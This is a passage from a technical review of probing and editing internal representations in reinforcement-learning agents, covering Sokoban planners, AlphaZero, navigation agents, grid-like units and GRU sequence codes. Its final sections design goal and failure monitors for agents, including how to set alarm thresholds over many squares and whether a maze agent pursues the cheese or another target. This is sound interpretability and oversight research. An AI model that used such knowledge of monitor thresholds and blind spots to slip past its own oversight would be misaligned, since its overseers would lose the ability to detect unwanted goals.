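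The maximum matters here because averaging dilutes a signal confined to one square. If a grid next-action channel is 0.8 at the agent's square and 0 elsewhere, its mean over 100 squares is 0.008, while its maximum is 0.8.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these channels by editing them to change the agent's next move. The edits succeeded 99.7% of the time for the pooled channels and 98.9% for the grid channels, the highest rates of any group of channels in the network. These results are also the least surprising, because the head receives the pooled channels directly. The edit therefore comes after the network has selected a move, so it shows how the choice is passed to the head but not how the network makes it.

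The arrangement recurs across training runs. In each of five networks, an automatic search found three or four channels whose average over the board predicted the next move in a particular direction almost perfectly.

The small replacement head in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also uses the plane. It computes a score for each direction at every square, then combines the mean score, the maximum score and the share of squares with a positive score. Fitting the weights to imitate the original head on 3,000 levels gave 1.21 for the mean, −0.06 for the maximum and 0.21 for the share. The mean evidently contributes most to the result, as you would expect if pooling has already spread the move across the board. Since a plane has the same mean on a board of any size, this probably also helps the head work on larger levels.

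### What the value probes count

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also reports linear regressions that predict the output of the DRC's value head. The ranges cover probes on different layers.

| Probe input | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Whole map | 97.7–99.7% |
| Average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| One square | 41.0–79.2% |

Averaging over squares discards location but barely lowers the probe's score, so a tiled channel direction, which uses the same channel weights at every square, is almost as good as an arbitrary direction over the whole map. We would expect this if the network stored the quantity as a sum over squares or as a plane with the same value at every square. The single-square scores fit a sum better, since a probe could read the value from any one square of a plane. Those scores are still fairly high for a sum, but pooling copies summaries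 of the whole board to each square, and the single-square probes probably read those summaries.

The researchers suggest that the whole-map and averaged probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on, a number that almost determines the value. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the value head itself probably counts active squares in the path channels.

The rewards allow a rough check of whether a count could do this well. Suppose one box remains and the agent will finish in n steps. The last step earns 1 for the box and 10 for the level, each step costs 0.1, and training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. The value is then

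V(n) = 11 × 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03

which gives 7.5, 4.6, 2.6 and 1.0 for 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps. The curve bends, but a straight line explains 98% of the variance among these four values. A linear count of remaining steps could therefore match the probes' scores. Squares aren't quite the same as steps, though, because an agent that crosses a square three times marks it only once.

The result is less impressive than it looks because the probes predict the value head's own output, not the reward the agent goes on to receive. The head computes that output from the last layer's hidden state, so a high score in that layer mainly shows that the head's calculation is nearly linear on these boards. High scores in the earlier layers are more informative.

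Neither paper reports an edit that tests the counting hypothesis. Such a test would have to measure the value output directly, because that output guides training but doesn't choose moves, so changing it need not affect behaviour. A researcher could activate extra squares in a path channel, away from any useful route, and check whether the value output falls. If it fell by a similar amount wherever the squares were, the value head would be counting active squares.

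By contrast, the probe for whether the agent is walking in a cycle did poorly. Always answering yes gave an F1 of 12.8%, which implies that only about 7% of the steps belonged to cycles. The label also depends on the future, since the first step away from a square is part of a cycle only if the agent later comes back. The low score is evidence against a linear signal for being in a cycle, but the network could still have a linear signal for whether its plan is ready, which doesn't require knowing the future.

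### Clocks in the walls

A Sokoban agent can benefit from tracking time because training episodes stopped at a random point between 91 and 120 steps, so an unfinished level is worth less late in an episode. In their notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe several activations that change slowly at the edge of the board. In channel 9 of the middle layer, the values on the surrounding walls rise steadily with each step. In channel 20 of the first layer, the value in the upper right corner starts at 0.47, drops to about 0 within a few steps and reaches 0.7 much later. In channel 25 of the last layer, the value at one square is negative and constant for the first half of an episode, then climbs.

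These look like values stored on wall squares, where they needn't interfere with the plan because no box or agent will ever move there. The observations are informal, and it is unclear from the note on channel 25 whether the square tracks time or value. Levels that the agent has made unsolvable could distinguish the two, because the agent walks in cycles on them until the time limit, so time passes while the expected reward stays low. Setting the square to its late-episode value at the start of a level would then show whether the agent uses it.

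A recurrent network can keep track of time by adding a constant to its cell state at every update. If the forget gate is 1, the cell state grows linearly with the number of updates. If the gate is 0.9 and the constant is 0.1, the cell state after t updates is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which is 0.65 after 10 updates, 0.88 after 20 and 0.99 after 40. The values get closer together over time, so late moments are harder to distinguish than early ones. A linear probe for the number of updates would fit poorly, even though each update produces a different value.

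Studies of timing in other agents have found more varied ways of encoding time. In *Interval Timing in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Deverett and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. Networks with and without memory both learned the task, but by different mechanisms. An agent without memory can keep time only through its surroundings, for example by moving so that its view changes as time passes. A probe may then decode the time from the agent's activations because they reflect the changing view, not because the network has an internal clock.

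*Time Cell Encoding in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Depends on Mnemonic Demands* (Lin and Richards, 2021) studied recurrent agents that had to remember a location during a delay. The activity of some units rose or fell steadily. Other units resembled the time cells in animal brains, each of which is active around a particular moment in the delay.

Both codes can be linearly decodable, but steering affects them differently. Suppose three time cells are active one after another, with activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 2, 3) reads the time perfectly. The smallest edit that moves its reading from 1 to 3 gives (1.14, 0.29, 0.43). The first cell is still the most active, and later layers receive a pattern that never occurs at any moment. With a single ramping unit, the same kind of edit would produce the correct activation.

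### Material and evaluation in chess networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a convolutional network with a search over possible moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on the network for a wide range of human chess concepts.

The network receives some global quantities directly as input. Of its 119 input maps, 14 for each of the last eight positions show the pieces and any repetitions. The other seven encode the side to move, the four castling rights, the number of moves since the last irreversible one and the total number of moves. A probe could therefore read the move number from any square of the input, and finding the move number in a deeper layer would show only that the network had kept it.

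A simple material count is also linear in the input. With the usual piece values, it is a tiled channel direction that adds 9 for each queen, 5 for each rook, 3 for each bishop or knight and 1 for each pawn, and subtracts the same amounts for the opponent's pieces. But McGrath and colleagues take many of their labels from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and use scores adjusted for the phase of the game. If a pawn is worth 1 in the middlegame and 1.2 in the endgame, the pawns' contribution is their count multiplied by a value that depends on the phase, which isn't linear in the piece maps.

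AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, each of which outputs an 8×8×256 tensor. The probes are whole-map directions with 16,384 weights, trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty during training pushes most weights to zero. McGrath and colleagues compare these probes with probes on the raw input and probes for random labels. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), also uses the untrained network as a baseline.

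For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the input, on the untrained network and for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps. Later in training, accuracy rose quickly with depth over about the first ten blocks and then levelled off. Training must have made these concepts linearly decodable, because neither the input nor a random network does.

After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. A probe's predictions of Stockfish's threats score also ended up less correlated with the actual score. The network may have discarded these quantities, replaced them with better ones of its own or stored them in a nonlinear form, and a drop in linear probe performance doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

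The errors of a probe for Stockfish's total score show that an evaluation in AlphaZero needn't be the same quantity as in Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe was furthest off. In all twelve where its prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't have to foresee the capture. AlphaZero's network may have to foresee it, because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange.

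AlphaZero's value head is itself built to add up a map. It first applies a 1×1 convolution with a rectifier, then a linear layer and tanh. Leaving out offsets,

v = tanh( Σ_k Σ_x Σ_y m_k(x, y) max(0, w_k · a(x, y)) )

Each w_k is a channel direction and each m_k is a spatial mask. A concept that a probe can find in the last block affects the value only if it changes one of these rectified scores.

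McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from concepts to see which ones go with a high value. When the fit used only differences in piece counts, the piece weights approached conventional values after 128,000 training steps. In a second fit with six broader concepts, material and space mattered first, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance, a Stockfish term, had almost no weight in the fit for the trained network, so it apparently didn't contribute to the value, although probes could find it in early layers. They could not find it in the last layer.

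This regression relates concepts to outputs without passing through the activations, so it can't show that the network uses a direction found by a probe. McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation, not causation. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* also represents concepts as vectors in the network's activations, and tests the concepts by teaching them to four leading grandmasters. This is evidence that people can learn from the concepts, but not that the network relies on the vectors.

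Experiments on small chess networks show why it matters to compare probe results with those from an untrained network. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) trained one agent on a 4×5 board and another on a 6×6 board, then probed both for four yes-or-no concepts. Each concept was probed using 250,000 positions where it was present and 250,000 where it was absent. In the smaller agent, a material advantage became decodable first, followed by a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training and a mating attack after about 50.

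Probes could detect a material advantage and a mating threat in the larger agent even before it was trained. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which carry information forward from the input. Having more pieces than the opponent is one threshold on a sum over the input maps, so a probe can detect a material advantage without the agent having learned anything.

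The smaller agent shows the opposite mismatch. It drew almost all its games, which is the correct result on its board, yet probes found only a weak representation of whether it was in check. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that check matters less on the smaller board for predicting legal moves. Alternatively, the agent could represent check nonlinearly.

### A score on the screen

Atari games show many global quantities on screen. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand and colleagues (2019) labelled variables in the games' memory, including scores, clocks and remaining lives, and trained linear probes to predict them from networks that process the screen. They used the probes to compare ways of training these networks, called encoders, without rewards. The encoders don't choose actions, so they can't be using the score to play, even when a probe can predict the score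 from them.

A game that displays its score puts a quantity with no location of its own at a particular place on the screen. Suppose a layer has a channel for each digit. A whole-map direction can read a two-digit score by giving the digit d a weight of 10d in the left position and d in the right one. A direction applied to the average over the board can't distinguish 12 from 21, because they contain the same digits. A whole-map probe could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the score from a layer that only recognizes digits, before any later layer has used them.

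The score also tends to rise as a game goes on, so a probe may pick up the stage of the game instead of the score itself. Hiding the digits would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on them. Changing only the digits would test whether the agent uses the score. If the agent's action probabilities stay the same across many situations, it probably ignores the display. If they change, the altered digits might have disturbed the agent by looking unfamiliar, so the next step is to copy only the activations at the digits' positions from one run into the other.

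## Agents whose memory is a single vector

Many recurrent agents, such as those with an ordinary LSTM, store their memory in a single vector whose entries are not tied to particular squares, unlike the DRC's ConvLSTM memory. A linear probe on this vector has one weight per entry, so a direction means the same as it does in a language model. But a navigating agent may need to remember a place, a map or a series of moves, and a linear probe can decode these only if the vector stores them in certain ways.

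### Storing places in one vector

The simplest code uses one direction per item. An agent at column x and row y could store h = x u + y v, where u and v are orthogonal, and a probe could then read each coordinate. A map needs many more directions. If m_i is 1 when cell i of the map is free and 0 when it is blocked, the code is

h = Σ_i m_i d_i

A linear probe can read every cell of every possible map exactly only if the directions d_i are linearly independent, so the map can't have more cells than h has numbers.

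An agent can also use a population of place-tuned units, each active around one location. A linear probe can read a coordinate from these units, just as it can read the time from time cells.

Grid cells, which neuroscientists found in the brains of mammals, cover more space with fewer units. Each cell is active at many places that form a triangular lattice, and groups of cells with different spacings together identify a place. A one-dimensional version with twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, shows what this does to a probe. Let three units A₀, A₁ and A₂ mark the remainder when the position is divided by 3, and four units B₀ to B₃ mark the remainder when it is divided by 4. These seven units distinguish all twelve positions. Position 0 activates A₀ and B₀, position 1 activates A₁ and B₁, position 4 activates A₁ and B₀, and position 9 activates A₀ and B₁. Positions 0 and 1 together activate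 the same four units as positions 4 and 9, so the readings of any linear probe must satisfy

ẑ(0) + ẑ(1) = ẑ(4) + ẑ(9)

The correct sums are 1 and 13. The best linear probe for the position explains only 16% of its variance, although the units determine the position exactly.

Yet a linear classifier can detect any single position. For example, A₀ + B₁ is 2 at position 9 and at most 1 elsewhere. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes the grid code as "non-linearly decodable". In this small example, a linear readout can't recover position as a number, but it can identify which of the twelve positions is encoded.

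A network can also update its position by rotating its state. *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation* (2018) represents position as a vector and movement as a matrix, so that

h(x + Δ) = M(Δ) h(x)

A linear probe can fit a step count well over a short range even when the network doesn't encode the count linearly. Suppose each step forward turns a pair of activations by 30 degrees, so that after t steps the pair is (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). A linear probe trained on steps 0 to 6 explains 98% of the variance in t over those steps, but its readings fall after step 6, and at step 12 it gives the same reading as at step 0.

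Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces*, decode position by following the state over time instead of reading it at one moment. In the example, this means adding up the turns, so a full circle counts as 360 degrees instead of zero. They use simulated grid cells and suggest the method for artificial agents whose states have the same ring-like structure. But the method needs a continuous recording, so it can't recover the step count from a single state.

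### Maps decoded from blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses without vision. At each step, the agent received the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. Its memory was a three-layer LSTM whose hidden and cell states contained 3,072 numbers in total. The agent reached the goal 95% of the time in houses it had never visited. An agent without memory almost never reached it, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 past steps.

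Collisions are linearly decodable from this memory. The agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than expected. A linear classifier detected collisions with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and one that used only ten of the vector's 3,072 numbers reached 96%.

The decoder that produced maps from the memory was nonlinear. It had two fully connected layers followed by convolutional layers, and it predicted which cells of a 96×96 map were free, but only within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Its predictions had an intersection over union of 32.5% with the true map, where a perfect map scores 100%. The score was 12.5% with the memory of an untrained LSTM that followed the same path, so training made the memory more informative about the layout.

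The decoder's success doesn't show that the memory contains a map. A 96×96 map has 9,216 cells, three times the number of values in the memory, so the cells can't all have independent directions. The decoder fills in part of the layout from what it has learned about houses. When the agent follows one wall, for example, the decoder often draws another wall parallel to it. The decoder could also infer which areas are free from a stored record of positions and collisions. Wijmans and colleagues don't report a linear decoder for the map, so we don't know how much of it is linearly decodable.

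Wijmans and colleagues also trained three-layer nonlinear decoders to recover where the agent had been. The average error was 1.0 metre for the agent's position 100 steps earlier, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoder received a memory from a different episode. Errors were larger for detours that looped back on themselves, which they interpret as the agent forgetting parts of the route that no longer matter.

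A transplant experiment tested whether the stored information is useful for navigation. After an agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to navigate with such memories, and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent's paths scored 85.0% on a measure of efficiency that gives 100% for always taking the shortest route, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Second agents given an empty memory, or a memory from an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower than those given a real one, so the memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points. Part of the remaining difference exists because the test leaves out episodes in which the first agent failed.

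The second agent also took shortcuts through places the first had not visited, and the memory helped equally on the way from the goal back to the start. These results show that the memory contains spatial information that a trained network can use. But the second agent could have learned to extract this information nonlinearly, and the experiment doesn't show that the first agent used it for the same purpose.

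An agent with a depth camera had a map overlap of 40.1%, slightly below the 42.9% for an untrained network, but its accuracy averaged over free and blocked cells was higher, at 61.8% against 53.1%. The agent may have less need to remember walls it can see.

### Grid-like units and the training that produces them

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, trained an LSTM to keep track of its position from its own velocity, a task called path integration. The LSTM fed a linear layer of 512 units, which the network used to predict the activity of simulated place cells and cells that indicate heading. Of these units, 129 (25%) were grid-like, meaning that their activity repeated across the arena in a hexagonal pattern. The proportion was similar when the network was retrained 100 times. No grid-like units appeared without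 regularization, such as randomly silencing half of the layer's units during training.

They then built this network into a navigation agent, in which a second LSTM chose the actions. This LSTM received the linear layer's current activity and a copy of the layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal. When the researchers replaced this copy with activity from a random location, the agent went straight there and circled. The agent therefore uses the stored vector as its destination.

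The agent's average score fell to 126.1 when the researchers silenced the most grid-like units in its goal vector, compared with 152.5 when they silenced units that weren't grid-like. This supports a special role for the grid-like units, though the agent still scored well without them. These units arose from supervised training on position, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would produce them.

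Banino and colleagues decoded the distance and direction to the goal from the LSTM that chooses actions. This LSTM might store the goal's location, but a different quantity could give the same result. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent policy's hidden state tracks the gradient of the value function, which points in the direction that would increase expected reward fastest. If the value at position x is −½|x − g|², where g is the goal, its gradient is g − x, the vector from the agent to the goal. A wall across the direct route would distinguish the two explanations, because the gradient would then point along the detour instead of straight at the goal.

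Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, dispute that path integration by itself produces grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the activation function and the format of the position output. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed even one grid-like unit. No such units appeared when the output was plain coordinates or simple bumps of activity around each place, but they did appear when each bump had a surrounding ring of inhibition with a particular shape. The width of this target pattern set the spacing of the grid.

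In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) reject the claim that grid cells are this fragile. Their theory, from *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, predicts hexagonal patterns in path-integrating networks whose activations can't be negative. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintain that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by a separate mechanism.

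The dispute matters less than it seems for anyone probing an agent, because even the theory of Sorscher and colleagues requires a condition besides path integration, so an agent that tracks its position well may have no grid-like units. Grid-like units also don't prove that an agent tracks its position. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports similar patterns in feedforward networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

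### Several items along one direction

A network can also store several items along the same direction and distinguish them by size. For example, let token a be (1, 0) and token b be (0, 1), and store a sequence of three tokens e₁, e₂ and e₃ as

h = e₁ + 0.4 e₂ + 0.16 e₃

The sequence a, b, b becomes (1, 0.56). To repeat it, the network outputs the token with the larger entry, a, and subtracts a from the state. This leaves (0, 0.56), so the next output is b. Subtracting 0.4b leaves (0, 0.16), so the last output is also b. This works whenever the scale factor is below 0.5, because each token then outweighs all the later ones together.

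The two entries of h always add up to 1.56, so the first entry alone identifies the sequence:

| First entry | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |

A linear classifier can only set one threshold along this line. A threshold of 0.8 identifies the first token perfectly. For the second token, the best threshold classifies six of the eight sequences correctly. The third token alternates between b and a from left to right, so no threshold classifies more than five correctly.

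Steering also works differently with this code, because the size of the coefficient determines which token changes. With an ordinary steering vector, a larger coefficient should strengthen the effect on one concept. Here, adding 0.16(a − b) to (1, 0.56) gives (1.16, 0.4), which changes only the third token, from b to a. Adding 0.4(a − b) instead changes only the second.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this kind of code in gated recurrent units (GRUs). They trained the networks to read up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. A GRU has a single state vector, which it updates with a gate z:

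h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ u

Here u is the new content. If the gate takes the values 1, 0.29 and 0.10 for three successive tokens, and u depends only on the current token, the tokens enter the final state with weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, each about 0.4 times the one before. In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually in this way. In one with 1,024 units, different groups of gates closed abruptly at different positions, which gave each position its own set of units.

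To test for a linear code, they searched for a separate subspace for each position and swapped its contents between two runs. The swap produced the correct sequence every time with 1,024 units but never with 64. They then tried an edit that adds the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled according to the position. It worked 87% of the time with 64 units, but only 21% of the time when they fixed the scaling parameters instead of learning them.

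The table shows how accurately various decoders recovered the sequence from the final state of a 64-unit GRU. Normally, the GRU receives each token it outputs as its next input. The right-hand column shows results for a GRU trained without this feedback.

| Decoder | GRU trained with feedback | GRU trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| Subtracts one token at a time | 97% | 96% |
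| New GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| New GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |

Csordás and colleagues attribute the magnitude code to the network's small state. A linear code has to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of token and position, while a magnitude code has to distinguish only 30 token directions. But the GRU without feedback was the same size, solved the task perfectly and had a mostly linear code, so a small state alone doesn't explain the result. Feedback matters because it identifies the token to subtract next.

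These networks learned from correct answers, not from rewards, so they are not evidence that policies store anything by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues also note that the code works when a network retrieves items in order or in reverse, but not when it must retrieve them in any order. An agent has to be able to look up parts of a map in any order, but it could carry out a planned series of moves one after another. The blind agents receive their previous action as input, which gives them the kind of feedback this code needs. A stored route would therefore be a sensible place to look for a magnitude code in a policy.

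### Nonlinear code or unsuitable probe?

When a linear probe fails, the researcher should first check the form of the target, because twelve linear classifiers, one for each position, can decode position from the remainder code even though a linear regression cannot.

The directions may also differ between the situations used to train the probe and those used to test it, as they can between a DRC's ticks. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses this problem in an LSTM that flies a drone and sometimes has to resume after another controller has taken over. The researchers fit a separate probe to the interrupted flights. If it succeeds where a probe trained on uninterrupted flights fails, the information is still linearly decodable.

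Combining data from the two situations can make a linear code look nonlinear. Suppose an activation equals the concept z before an interruption and −z afterwards. A separate probe for each situation recovers z perfectly, but a single probe trained on an equal mixture fails because the activation and z are then uncorrelated.

Csordás and colleagues ran a version of their subspace search that looks for pairs of neighbouring tokens. On 64-unit GRUs, its swaps worked 95% of the time without feedback and 1% of the time with it. Because the search succeeded without feedback, a fault in the search is unlikely to explain the failure with feedback.

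A policy's reward can help explain why a probe fails. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trains GRU policies on tasks with a hidden state that changes according to fixed rules, and measures reward and the accuracy of a probe for that state in the same training runs. Supervised training confirmed that a GRU can represent the state. If a policy earns a high reward on a task that can't be solved without the state, it must carry the necessary information in some form, so a failed probe suggests a nonlinear code or an unsuitable probe. If the probe fails and the reward is also low, the policy may never have learned the state.

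Replacing the linear probe with an MLP doesn't settle the question. An MLP can succeed by computing the concept from other information, as the map decoder for the blind agents may do. It can also fail when the information is present, as it did with the 64-unit GRU. In that case, knowing the form of the encoding helped more than using a flexible decoder.

An edit designed for a nonlinear code can also work on a linear one. The magnitude edit succeeded 94% of the time in the 1,024-unit GRU, although a linear probe decoded that network's state with 99% accuracy. The evidence for a nonlinear code in the 64-unit GRU is convincing because the magnitude edit worked there and the linear methods failed, although those methods worked on another network of the same size. No one has run a comparable test on the blind agents' maps. Training a linear decoder on the same memories, with the untrained LSTM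 as a baseline, would show how much of the map can only be decoded nonlinearly.

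## Designing probes and goal monitors for spatial activations

A probe can fail because its shape doesn't suit the concept, or succeed because the answer was already visible in the observation. Researchers therefore need to choose a probe together with its controls and an edit that tests whether the network uses the concept. In an agent with spatial maps, the right choice depends mainly on whether the concept belongs to one square, several squares or the whole board. A monitor, which raises an alarm when a reading looks wrong, must also combine many local readings into one decision.

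### Matching the probe to the concept

| Concept | Probe to try first | Most important control | Edit that tests causal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located object | 1×1, shared by all squares; 3×3 if its activity spreads | Squares where the object never appeared in training | Move the object's activations and see whether the agent follows |
| Planned move | 1×1 or 3×3, shared by all squares | The same probe on the raw observation | Change the planned move on a square and see whether the agent takes the new route |
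| Relation between objects | A patch that covers both; whole-map for comparisons such as "left of" | Boards where neither object's position predicts the relation | Move one object's activations so that the relation changes, then so that it doesn't |
| Global quantity | Average over the board, then whole-map | A prediction from the step number alone | Shift the quantity everywhere it is stored, within its normal range |

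If a probe for an object's location is shared across squares and fails on squares held out of its training data, the network probably represents the object differently there. Edge squares need a separate test because of padding.

Labels for planned moves come from what the agent does later, and successive steps of an episode have nearly identical boards and labels. The researcher should therefore reserve whole levels for testing, not individual steps. The raw-observation baseline matters because a probe can often guess a sensible move from the board alone. When the researcher inserts a vector into the activations, the test should be whether the agent's route changes, since a change in the decoded plan may only mean that the probe detects the inserted vector.

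A patch probe can detect some relations with a single threshold. Suppose one channel marks boxes with 1s and another marks targets the same way. A probe with a weight of 4 on the box channel at the centre square and 1 on the target channel at each of the four neighbouring squares outputs at least 5 when the centre has a box with a target beside it, and at most 4 otherwise. But if boxes beside targets are usually in corners, a trained probe may detect corners instead. Balancing the boards so that boxes are in corners equally often with and without a target beside them removes this shortcut.

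For a global quantity, researchers should compare the probes before choosing an edit, because the right edit depends on how the network stores the quantity. Many global quantities drift during an episode, so the step number alone may predict them well.

### Baselines for probes and edits

An untrained network is often a harder baseline to beat than the raw observation, because its random weights turn the input into many new features that a linear probe can use. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* shows how much this can matter. One of its policies, π0.5, is a transformer that joins a vision-language backbone to a smaller "action expert", which produces the robot's movements. The paper evaluates probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

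On a physical robot, probes for concepts such as holding an object reached a median AUROC of 0.998 in the trained backbone. Probes on an untrained copy still reached 0.87, because the copy received the camera image and the joint readings. In the action expert, probes reached 0.51 on the untrained copy and at least 0.997 on the trained one. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of learning in the action expert than in the backbone.

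Shuffling the labels between episodes tests whether the training and test sets share near-identical boards. They probably do if the probe still beats chance on the test data.

The usual control for an edit is a random direction of the same length, but it works less well in a small convolutional layer than in a large transformer. In n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with any given direction, which is 0.18 for 32 channels and 0.03 for the 1,024 activations at each position in π0.5's action expert. Some random directions in a 32-channel layer will therefore overlap noticeably with the probe's direction. The researcher should try many random directions, as well as directions for unrelated concepts, along which the activations already vary in ordinary play.

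### Sixty-four squares and one alarm

Suppose a monitor looks for an unwanted planned move on each square of an 8×8 board, with a threshold that gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary squares. If the squares were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the board would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.47

Max pooling has the same false-alarm rate, because the largest of the 64 scores exceeds the threshold whenever any of them does.

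To bring the rate for the whole board down to 1%, each square needs a false-alarm rate p such that

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ = 0.01

This gives p = 0.000157. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 1% by the number of squares, gives 0.000156. If the ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.60 standard deviations above the mean. The stricter threshold misses more real events. An unwanted move that raises the average score on its square by 4 standard deviations would be detected 95% of the time with the old threshold and 65% with the new one.

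Averaging the scores avoids the 64 chances of a false alarm, but it hides a local event. If the squares are independent, the standard deviation of the average is one eighth that of a single score. A rise of 4 standard deviations on one square raises the average by 4/64 of a single score's standard deviation, which is half the standard deviation of the average. The maximum is therefore better for detecting an event on one square, while the average is better for detecting a quantity that shifts every square a little.

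However, scores on neighbouring squares are not independent. Adjacent 3×3 kernels share six of their nine input squares, one object can activate several squares, and a pooling step can copy the same summary to every square. If the 64 squares formed 16 groups of four with identical scores, the false-alarm rate at the original threshold would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, and if all 64 scores were identical, it would be 1%. The Bonferroni correction still works, because the chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, but it sets the threshold higher than necessary when the scores rise and fall together.

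A researcher can avoid modelling the dependence between scores by measuring the maximum directly. For example, they could record the highest score across all squares and steps in each of 99 ordinary episodes and use the largest as the threshold. If a new ordinary episode comes from the same distribution, each of the 100 episodes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm in the new episode is 1%. This rate already accounts for repeated checks, because each maximum covers a whole episode. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per board would give at least one false alarm in 63% of episodes with 100 independent steps. The calculation does not hold if the new levels come from a different distribution than the recorded ones.

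### What a map of the cheese leaves out

A well-calibrated goal monitor is useful only if it measures the right concept. For example, the channels that track the cheese aren't enough on their own to predict which goal the agent will pursue.

Mini and colleagues measured how well the layout of a maze predicts the agent's choice. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to their 5,239 mazes with a decision square. It used three distances:

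- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The regression was 82.4% accurate at predicting whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. This is 38% fewer errors than the baseline.

Greater distances made the agent less likely to reach the cheese, and all three coefficients kept their signs over 2,000 random splits of the data. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. Dropping either the number of steps to the cheese or the straight-line distance to it left accuracy at about 82%, probably because the two tend to rise together and one can largely replace the other. An efficient agent's behavior would depend on the number of steps but not the straight-line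 distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

The cheese's location alone is enough to make part of this prediction. The distance from the cheese to the corner doesn't depend on the walls, and a regression on that distance alone was 77.3% accurate. A perfect map of the cheese could therefore provide at least half of the improvement over the baseline. The other two distances depend on the decision square, and finding that square requires the layout of the walls.

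Mini and colleagues take the predictability as evidence that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts. But an agent that always wanted the cheese and was bad at finding distant cheese would produce a similar pattern. In some mazes, the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. A monitor that predicts whether the agent will reach the cheese may therefore detect a difficult maze instead of a change of goal.

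A monitor for the goal itself would need to identify where the corner is, where the two routes separate and which target the later layers favour. The channels that favour going up or right are not enough, because both targets require the same moves before the routes separate, and afterwards the agent's behaviour already reveals its choice.

A useful test would give the monitor only activations from before the decision square and compare its accuracy with the regression's 82.4% on the same mazes. If the monitor did no better, measuring the maze would work just as well. If it did better, a researcher could find pairs of mazes with similar distances but different outcomes and, within each pair, swap the component that the monitor reads. If the network uses that component to select its target, the agent's choices should switch too.

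### Failure monitors for robots

Several research groups tested monitors on robot policies in 2026. Most of these policies are transformers, which apply the same weights at every token position, much as a convolution does at every square. But their tokens include words and future actions as well as image patches, and their activations aren't laid out on a padded board. For convolutional agents, the experimental designs are therefore more relevant than the particular directions or layers that worked.

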